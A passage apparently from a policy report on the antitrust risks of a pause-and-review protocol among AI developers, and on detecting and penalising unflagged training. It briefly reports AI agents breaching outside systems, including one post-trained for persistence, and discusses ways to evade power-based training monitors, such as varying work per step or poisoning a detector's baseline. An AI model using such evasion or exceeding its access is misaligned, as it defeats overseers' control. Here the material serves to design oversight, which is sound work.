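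The joint hold is the hardest to classify under competition law. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement among developers to pause could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

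A hold on Heron alone avoids that last problem. It still restricts output, but only for one model and one stated reason, and Norvane remains free to compete. An agreement to slow everyone down isn't limited to one model or one reason. According to Holland & Knight, developers might agree under Amodei's plan to restrict training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each of these restrictions would limit competition in developing the product itself, whether or not any particular model was dangerous.

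Felstead also points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also prove that an agreement exists. A vague protocol would leave plaintiffs with less evidence, but Larkfield would then have no reason to trust Norvane. Developers who want an effective protocol therefore cannot plausibly deny that they made an agreement, so they have to defend its terms.

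### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other paying subscribers across the country (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times).

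The plaintiffs allege that the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The Hindustan Times article *'Violates antitrust laws'* reported that they also allege it began months earlier, and cite the July statement "Pacing the Frontier".

The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence in 1978 for much the same reason. The plaintiffs don't deny that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled safety. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,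 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

The first weak point in an antitrust case would be the evidence of an agreement. Four executives who publicly support the same idea may not have promised one another anything, and Amodei wrote in his essay that some coordination would need government support. The July statement called for the US government to act, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together.

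The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two recent cases about hotels that used shared pricing software, in which courts reached different results on similar evidence. A federal appeals court revived a claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City, partly because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors gave the software private data. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in Northern California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. The allegations differed, so neither decision settles the AI case, but the Las Vegas ruling is the more difficult precedent for the subscribers.

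The companies' private talks may give the plaintiffs better evidence. Three days before the lawsuit, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks. Those talks would help the defence if they covered only incidents and safeguards, but if they covered training schedules or release dates, the public statements would look more like the announcement of a deal.

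Harm is the second weak point in the plaintiffs' case. They would have to show that weaker competition harmed subscribers, and six days is a short time for a slowdown to make Claude or ChatGPT worse. They could instead ask for an order against threatened harm, but would still need evidence of what the companies would otherwise have released. The Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. The consumers had offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without those agreements.

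The Legal 500's update of 8 November mentions no ruling in the AI case, and no later ruling is known. A dismissal for lack of an agreement would not help Larkfield much, because a signed protocol would be evidence of one.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and wrote that the government should mediate discussions between AI companies, "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

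Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected on 15 September. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in remarks quoted by Mondaq. He feared that large developers would use costly rules to exclude smaller ones and then use the exemption to avoid competing with each other.

Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said those laws don't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

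Stanley Woodward, who now runs that division, offered on 17 September to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). This is much broader than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have also asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

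Kanter and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Developers probably need no exemption to warn one another about a stolen password or build a test together, but they probably do need one to agree to train more slowly. A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough, because companies could still break the law by agreeing to a slowdown.

Ferguson's concern about competition is reasonable, but it applies less to reviewing individual models than to an exemption for slowing the whole industry. Kanter's reading would allow most of the duties in a flag-and-review protocol, with the joint hold as the main exception. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of antitrust experts consulted for the paper. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries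 have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### What the available routes protect

| Route | What it could cover | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Technical information about cyber threats | Federal agencies are unlikely to object | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | The plan described in the request | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue | Others can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
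| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, including work on tests | Rule of reason, and single instead of treble damages after notification | Does not cover most limits on members' own research or sales |
| The Act's extension to standards bodies | Writing and applying voluntary standards | The same two protections for the standards body | Does not protect the companies that take part |
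| Legislation | Whatever Congress specifies | An exemption, or a legal duty that replaces the agreement | Congress has to pass it |

#### Guidance and review letters

The Justice Department and the FTC issued the 2014 statement to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq, the statement covers technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers or business plans. Larkfield could reasonably rely on the same reasoning to report how Heron obtained a password. The statement offers little help with a hold, because a hold directly affects output.

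Woodward has said that the department is considering an update for AI. The two agencies have also opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaborations between competitors, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked for protection for safety work. No such guidance on AI safety is known to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department published an AI memo on 3 December, but Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it dealt with how corporations use AI and comply with existing laws.

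Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Larkfield and Norvane could submit the whole protocol, including the hold, and learn which clauses worried the department. They would need one letter for the protocol, not one for each flag. A favourable letter would not stop subscribers from suing, though courts may find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq. The letter would also lose its value if the companies started doing something they had not described.

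#### Joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, plus interest and costs, instead of triple that amount. If subscribers proved that they lost $50 million because of a joint testing project, for example, the companies would owe $50 million plus interest and costs, instead of $150 million.

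Holland & Knight call this protection partial. The Act covers joint experiments and the exchange of research results, so Larkfield and Norvane could build a hacking test together. But it excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's confidential information. It also excludes most agreements about how members market their products. A hold on Heron's training would probably fall under the first exclusion, and a hold on its release under the second.

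In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop voluntary standards. Such an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The planned Standards Authority could qualify if it met these conditions, but a body controlled by three large developers probably wouldn't. Even if the authority qualified, the protection would cover only the authority itself, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could still face treble damages for what they agreed through it.

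#### Legislation

Only Congress can create a new exemption from the federal antitrust laws. It did so for cybersecurity in 2015, when it temporarily let companies exchange technical information about threats. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. It is uncertain whether the exemption will become law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress was still preparing to release the bill's final text in early December.

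A law that required developers to stop at specified danger levels would solve the problem more cleanly. Felstead explains that companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring, but he considers such a law unlikely in the near term. Existing duties help a little. For example, a clause that only repeats SB 53's deadline for incident reports adds almost no antitrust risk.

### The European Union

An American exemption would not protect Larkfield in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU, even if companies sign them elsewhere. It lists agreements that limit "technical development", so an agreement to slow development would be at least as risky in the EU as in the United States.

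In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An AI protocol has the opposite aim, to make products safer, but the case shows that European regulators distinguish shared technical standards from shared limits on progress.

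Article 101 permits a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A hold on one dangerous model has a better chance of meeting these conditions than a limit on all training. Companies normally have to assess this themselves, because the Commission no longer approves agreements in advance. Its guidelines are most favourable to voluntary standards that anyone can help write. A binding protocol would not fully fit that description, because companies would have to follow it even though anyone could help write it.

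### Drafting choices that lower the risk

| Subject | Riskier draft | Safer draft |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Members send flags to a committee of members | Each member sends its flags only to an independent reviewer |
| Release dates | Members tell one another when they plan to launch | Only the reviewer learns the date |
| Decisions | Members vote on whether Heron may launch | The reviewer decides on Heron under its contract with Larkfield, and other companies decide about their own models |
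| Membership | Founders choose whom to admit | Any developer that accepts the published terms may join |
| Criteria | The reviewer may stop "unacceptable" models | The protocol publishes its thresholds in advance, and developers can appeal |

A flag contains information that competitors should not exchange, such as planned computation, test scores and launch dates. An independent reviewer can receive this information without passing it on. But the hotel cases show that a risk remains when several competitors give private information to one organisation and follow its decisions. The reviewer should therefore judge Heron only on evidence about Heron. If the reviewer extended the hold because Norvane was also running late, it would be coordinating their launches.

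The public list of filings could also reveal a developer's release plans. If it showed that Heron's 30-day release review had just begun, Norvane could estimate the launch date. The list could instead record release filings after the decision, and the reviewer could still warn other developers immediately about any urgent vulnerability.

With separate decisions, Larkfield might have to stop while Norvane continued work on a model with the same fault. A joint hold would solve this problem, but the protocol could also solve much of it by having a serious finding about Heron trigger a review of Norvane's model under Norvane's own contract. The reviewer would impose a second hold only if it found the fault there too. Norvane would then stop because of evidence about its own model, rather than because Larkfield had failed a test.

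The conditional start described earlier also raises the antitrust risk, because each company's promise would clearly depend on the others' and none could claim to have acted alone. Members could begin with incident warnings and common tests, and ask the Justice Department for a review letter before they activate the clause on holds.

Open membership and published criteria help answer Ferguson's objection about moats. A small developer should be able to see the test, pay an affordable fee, and challenge a criterion that favours the founders' methods. Membership should not be a condition for buying chips or cloud services, since a developer that could not join might then be unable to compete.

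The regular meetings that the White House Accord's signatories promised need limits too. An agenda could confine them to tests, incidents and safeguards. If someone from Norvane mentioned a launch date, even informally, a competition lawyer attending the meeting could stop the conversation and record an objection.

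## Detecting work that was never flagged

An independent reviewer can judge only the work that companies flag. If Larkfield secretly trains a second model, Egret, no deadline starts and no hold applies. The projects a company has most reason to hide are often the most worrying, because it gains most from secrecy when it expects reviewers to stop the work.

### Why a flag may be missing

A team may fail to notice that its work meets a trigger, for example because it wrongly believes a test environment is isolated. Nightly software checks can catch many such mistakes by comparing permission settings and chip use with the list of flags. The team has little reason to resist the correction.

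In other cases the company knows the facts but reads the rule differently, as OpenAI did when it decided that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was not a security incident. That kind of dispute needs a ruling from someone outside the company, because more monitoring would not settle it. Larkfield could log every project it considered flagging but decided not to, with the reason, and let the reviewers read the log each month. Larkfield could not easily claim later that a project missing from the log had been a borderline case.

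Deliberate concealment is harder to detect, because people who hide a project can also falsify the log and the permission settings. An investigator then needs evidence that the company does not control or would find hard to fake.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing records | Chip time that no declared project explains | Small projects, and the purpose of the work | The auditor learns how much computing each project uses, which hints at the company's plans |
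| Sampled audits | Listed projects that needed a flag | Projects that the company left off the list | The auditor reads designs and results from many harmless projects |
| Interviews | Relabelled projects, and habits that nobody writes down | Work known only to people who stay silent | Staff may give away unrelated secrets |
| Employees who report wrongdoing | The purpose of a project, even a small one | Anything that worried nobody, or that staff were afraid to report | The employee chooses what leaves the company |
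| Incidents noticed by outsiders | Behaviour that reaches other people's systems | Anything that stays inside the company | Low for the developer, though the victim may have to share its own logs |

Larkfield's computing records could be false, so an auditor would compare them with another company's. The cloud supplier has billing records if Larkfield rents its chips, and the electricity company at least has records of how much power they use if Larkfield owns them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the general method compute accounting, in which data centre operators keep a register of the jobs they run and show that a large enough share of chip time did not go into a large training run.

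Suppose Larkfield has 120,000 chips, which provide 86.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its declared projects account for 80 million of them. At the speed assumed for Heron, the other 6.4 million would be enough for about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A hidden run would need about 11 months at that rate to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a single month's gap is large enough for almost three training runs the size of DeepSeek's V3. The unexplained hours could also come from idle or broken chips, so the auditor would have to ask for maintenance records before drawing any conclusion.

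A sampled audit works well for projects on the company's list. The random audit of 46 unflagged projects described earlier has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the four that needed restraint. At half a week per project, it would take 23 reviewer-weeks. But if Larkfield leaves Egret off the list, the audit cannot select it. The auditor should therefore build a separate list from payroll records, access permissions and chip bills, and investigate any project that appears on only one of the two lists.

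Interviews can explain such a mismatch. An auditor might ask engineers on several teams, without their managers present, which models they used last month, and then compare the answers. This may fail if staff have been coached to give the same false answers or are too frightened to answer. An embedded evaluator could ask more casually over several months, but only if the company lets them speak to enough people.

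Outsiders can notice an incident without knowing who caused it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed its breach before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Reuters later reported that the agent behind the breach had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company. A protocol could shorten the search for the source by requiring every member to check its own logs within 48 hours of a victim reporting an unexplained automated attack. This would have helped in July, since the evidence was already in OpenAI's logs.

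### Verifying large training runs

Recent research has looked for ways to check a data centre without trusting its operator. One approach is to look for signs of training in the building's power use. In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips process a batch of data together, exchange results and start the next batch, so the building's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked this pattern with the Viterbi algorithm, which uses noisy data to find the most likely way a quantity changed over time.

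On simulated power readings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only a meter that took two readings a second. The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

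The disguise also increased the computation the operator needed to reach the same result, by 93 to 267 per cent in small-scale training. If the same increase applied to Heron, its 87 days of training would become 168 to 319 days. Nobody has shown that it would apply at that scale, and real data centres may be messier than simulated ones.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to AI chips, using a sensor that needs no help from the operator. He trained a detector to recognize permitted work (idle chips and inference, which means running a finished model to get answers) and to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

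One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it is typical, 1,000 such monitors would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day. More seriously, Kimpson found that if the operator secretly runs training while the model is learning what permitted work looks like, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. An inspector would therefore have to choose the work for that first recording and watch it run.

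Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If Larkfield claims that it used its chips on Tuesday to train a harmless model, the inspector reruns part of the job and compares the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the results may not match exactly even when the work was honestly declared, because they depend on the type of chip and on small random differences in how the hardware behaves. In some experiments, these random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, since the inspector needs stored data, and checking inference may involve customers' private requests.

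A data centre could also make large training runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing chips into small groups with slow connections to anything outside the group. The groups could not exchange results fast enough to train one large model together in the usual way.

### Small runs, post-training and internal use

These methods are most useful at a site that has promised not to train models. Larkfield trains models every day with its reviewers' knowledge, so an inspector learns little from an alarm that detects training. The inspector needs to know which model is being trained, which requires matching the power readings to a register of declared jobs.

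A small run can go undetected if it uses less chip time than the records leave unexplained. Suppose Larkfield used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of extra post-training to make Heron more persistent, as OpenAI did with the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. This would take 1.6 per cent of the month's chip time, while more than 7 per cent is unexplained. The work might also fit inside one of the small groups of chips designed to prevent large runs. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect because the model spends much of its time on practice attempts, which are a form of inference and may look like permitted work on a meter.

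Power meters can detect almost nothing about internal deployment. If 300 engineers use Heron without approval, their requests draw power much as customers' requests do. An auditor would need access logs showing who used which version, and those logs may contain the company's unreleased code. People are therefore likely to be a better source of evidence than chips for small runs, post-training and internal use.

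### Protection for employees who speak up

Reporting a concern can be expensive for an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

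California's SB 53 now protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, including SB 53 itself, and reports this to the authorities. Covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, they can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. A developer may not use a contract to stop them.

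Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its board every quarter. If a covered employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which has to justify its conduct.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies several gaps:

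- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often use them for safety tests.
- A covered employee's warning about a danger counts only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The law doesn't explicitly protect an employee who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent.
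- The company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and the law does not explicitly forbid it to try.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

Early drafts of California's AI safety law extended whistleblower protections to contractors, board members and corporate officers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final amendment removed all three groups, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

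If Larkfield has only promised to flag Egret under a voluntary protocol, failing to flag it breaks no law, so an ordinary employee who reports the failure may have no protection. Larkfield could fix this by including the protocol in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and lets any employee report a failure to do so. The law's list of recipients for protected reports also omits the protocol's reviewer, so members would have to promise by contract not to punish anyone, including a contractor, who takes a concern to the reviewer.

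The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. An employee who won a case would get their job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights.

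The bill is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

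The bill would leave gaps even if it passed. As The Legal 500 points out, it offers no financial reward, unlike the programme for reporting securities fraud. It protects reports to regulators, members of Congress and managers, but not to journalists or a private reviewer.

### Combining the channels

Suppose the chance of discovering Egret is 0.2 through computing records, 0.3 through an employee's report and 0.1 through an incident that outsiders notice. If these channels are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore:

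1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50

The same precaution can defeat several channels, so real channels are not independent. If Larkfield gives Egret to five trusted people on a small cluster with no internet connection, it has less chip time to explain, fewer people who might object, and a model that is less likely to reach anyone else's systems. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful. The invented figures below keep the same average for each channel.

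| Chance of discovery | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing records | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Employee's report | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Incident noticed outside | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| At least one channel | 73% | 16% | 45% |

The overall chance of discovery falls from 50 to 45 per cent, but a careful company faces only a 16 per cent chance. In the first game between Larkfield and Norvane, a penalty that was sure to be imposed had to exceed 1 to make compliance worthwhile. With a 16 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

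Better meters would add little to the chance of detecting the careful project. Doubling the chance that computing records reveal it, to 10 per cent, would raise the total chance of detection to only 21 per cent. If stronger protection for employees tripled the chance that one of them reports it, to 30 per cent, the total would reach 35 per cent. Auditors can also use an employee's report to decide which records to open, which makes the other evidence more useful.

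### Work abroad or outside the scheme

If a foreign developer has not joined the protocol, an auditor has no right to see its project list or interview its staff. Chip sales provide some evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would limit a hidden cluster to roughly a million chips, enough to train ten models of Heron's size at once. According to the paper, a secret site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide but cannot be ruled out.

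Small research projects are harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares the search with past efforts to uncover secret weapons programmes, and notes that chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint. It suggests using intercepted communications, informants and sting operations to find them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would likewise rely mainly on intelligence from member governments, including about countries that had not signed. An industry body has no such powers, so it could do little more than pass its suspicions to a government.

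A member might also move work to a subsidiary abroad. SB 53's definition of "affiliate" would cover this case. It includes anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the protocol covered affiliates, Larkfield would have to flag Egret wherever a subsidiary trained it.

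That clause would not cover an independent foreign company that trained Egret and sold Larkfield the weights. A data centre may also benefit someone other than its owner. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. The protocol could apply the duty to the model as well as to its training, so that Larkfield had to file a flag before using or selling a powerful model that someone else had trained. It would still not cover a foreign developer that kept such a model for itself.

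Employees abroad also have less protection. California's law covers only people with employment contracts under Californian law, and the federal bill has no clause on staff in other countries. Larkfield could extend its contractual promise against retaliation to every affiliate and let affiliates' staff report directly to the reviewer. If the only person willing to reveal Egret is an engineer at the subsidiary, that engineer would otherwise have no safe way to do it.

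## Enforcing the protocol without new law

Suppose the engineer at the subsidiary does report Egret. If the protocol is voluntary, no court will fine Larkfield merely for failing to file a flag, so somebody else has to make the omission expensive. In the first game between Larkfield and Norvane, a company gained 1 point by skipping a review. If a point is worth $100 million and a carefully hidden project has a 16 per cent chance of discovery, being discovered must cost the company more than $625 million for compliance to pay.

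Existing contracts and laws give several parties some power to impose a loss.

| Who acts | Against whom | What they can do | What would make them refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | A member that breaks its rules | Fine, suspend or expel it | The body needs the member's fees and prestige |
| Cloud or chip supplier | A developer that depends on its hardware | Suspend a job or delay deliveries | Lost revenue, or a stake in the developer |
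| Company or government customer | A developer that sells to it | Withhold payment or leave | No other model is as good, or switching costs too much |
| Insurer | A developer it covers | Raise the premium, narrow the cover or contest a claim | Another insurer offers easier terms |
| Investors | A developer that misled them | Sell, sue or vote against directors | Fast development raises the value of their shares |
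| FTC or state attorney general | A developer that misled consumers | Demand documents, sue and seek a court order | Weak evidence, few staff or political pressure |

### Membership contracts

Members of an industry body can agree in advance to pay a fine for any unflagged project. American courts often refuse to enforce a fixed sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes, and a flat $625 million would look like a punishment. The contract could instead charge Larkfield for the investigation and for the sales other members lost while waiting for their own reviews. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, says that antitrust rules also often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members. A panel of outsiders applying published penalties is therefore safer than a vote by Norvane and the other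 members.

Expulsion takes away only the benefits of Larkfield's membership. If no customer asks for proof of membership, expulsion mainly frees Larkfield from reviews, and the reviewers can no longer examine the work of the one company they know has broken the rules. The body could first withdraw benefits, such as its certificate and access to shared test tools, while still requiring Larkfield to file.

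The body might hesitate to do even that. If four founders paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. Members could reduce this pressure by paying several years' fees in advance.

### Suppliers and customers

Larkfield's cloud supplier could stop Egret within minutes by suspending the account, but this would also stop Larkfield's legitimate work and end the supplier's income from it. That income is about $173 million a month if Larkfield rents its 120,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The contract could instead let the supplier suspend only large jobs that have no flag number, which would catch a second Heron but not a small post-training run. A chip maker has less power than a cloud supplier because it can withhold future deliveries but can't take back chips it has sold.

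Some suppliers would also have to act against their own investments, and a supplier that profits when a developer grows has little incentive to interrupt its work. In 2024, the FTC examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Customers can make the loss much larger if enough of them use the same clause. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that paid at least $1 million in the past year, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Suppose Larkfield has 1,900 customers that each pay exactly $1 million, and every contract requires Larkfield to refund a third of the annual fee if it hides a project that needed a flag. Discovery would cost Larkfield about $633 million, just above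 the amount needed. If only one customer had the clause, Larkfield would lose about $333,000.

A bank that has built its software around Heron may not want to enforce the clause if doing so would damage the relationship. An automatic refund would help, because the bank would not have to threaten to leave.

A government agency can put the same condition in its contracts without a new law. But the agency may waive the condition if Heron is the best tool for defending its networks, and a new administration can drop it, as happened with the purchasing rule for synthetic DNA.

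### Insurers and investors

Before covering Larkfield, an insurer can ask whether every project that met a trigger went to review. If Larkfield conceals Egret, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy or refuse a later claim.

Insurers care only about the losses they might have to pay. If a policy covers up to $500 million and an accident causes $5 billion of damage, the premium reflects at most a tenth of the harm. Insurers also have few past claims to help them estimate the chance of such an accident. A developer that dislikes an insurer's questions can look for another insurer or, if it is rich enough, go without cover.

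Investors have a different source of power, because a company that sells shares to the public must not mislead them about important risks. Anthropic filed publicly for a share offering on 26 October 2026. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the company listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass government surveillance among the technology's risks in the filing. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

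Such warnings can protect a company from lawsuits as well as inform investors. A shareholder who reads "Our models may cause harm" learns little about whether reviewers have put a hold on Heron. A statement that Larkfield had flagged every covered training run would be much easier to disprove. If Larkfield made that statement while hiding Egret, and its share price fell when investors found out, shareholders could sue.

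The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic might be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion after its offering. At the lower figure, a 0.05 per cent fall would cost shareholders $750 million, more than the amount needed in the example. But shares often move more than that on an ordinary day, and shareholders bear the loss whether or not they knew about the project. They may also welcome a secret project if they expect it to succeed.

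### Broken promises and consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. "Larkfield cares about safety" is probably too vague to be proved false, but "Larkfield flags every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" would be false if Larkfield hid one such run, even if the resulting model never went on sale. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to the people who bought Heron.

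A first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine. The order can last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, and the company can be fined for each breach. One proven deception could therefore make a voluntary rule binding on the company that broke it.

The law applies most easily to companies that promise something specific, so lawyers may advise Larkfield to write "where appropriate" into every commitment. Competitors that promise nothing are harder to accuse. Customers can counter the incentive to make vague promises, or none, by refusing to buy without a definite one.

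#### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an ABC News report republished by The Pulse of NH, says the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

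On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *Scoop*, Axios). The agency could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. It took a similar approach in an earlier inquiry into OpenAI, demanding the company's advertisements, its statements about risks, and any research on how consumers understood them (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*).

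On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. The inquiry also includes METR, which could discourage employees from speaking openly to outside evaluators if they think the government may obtain the evaluators' notes.

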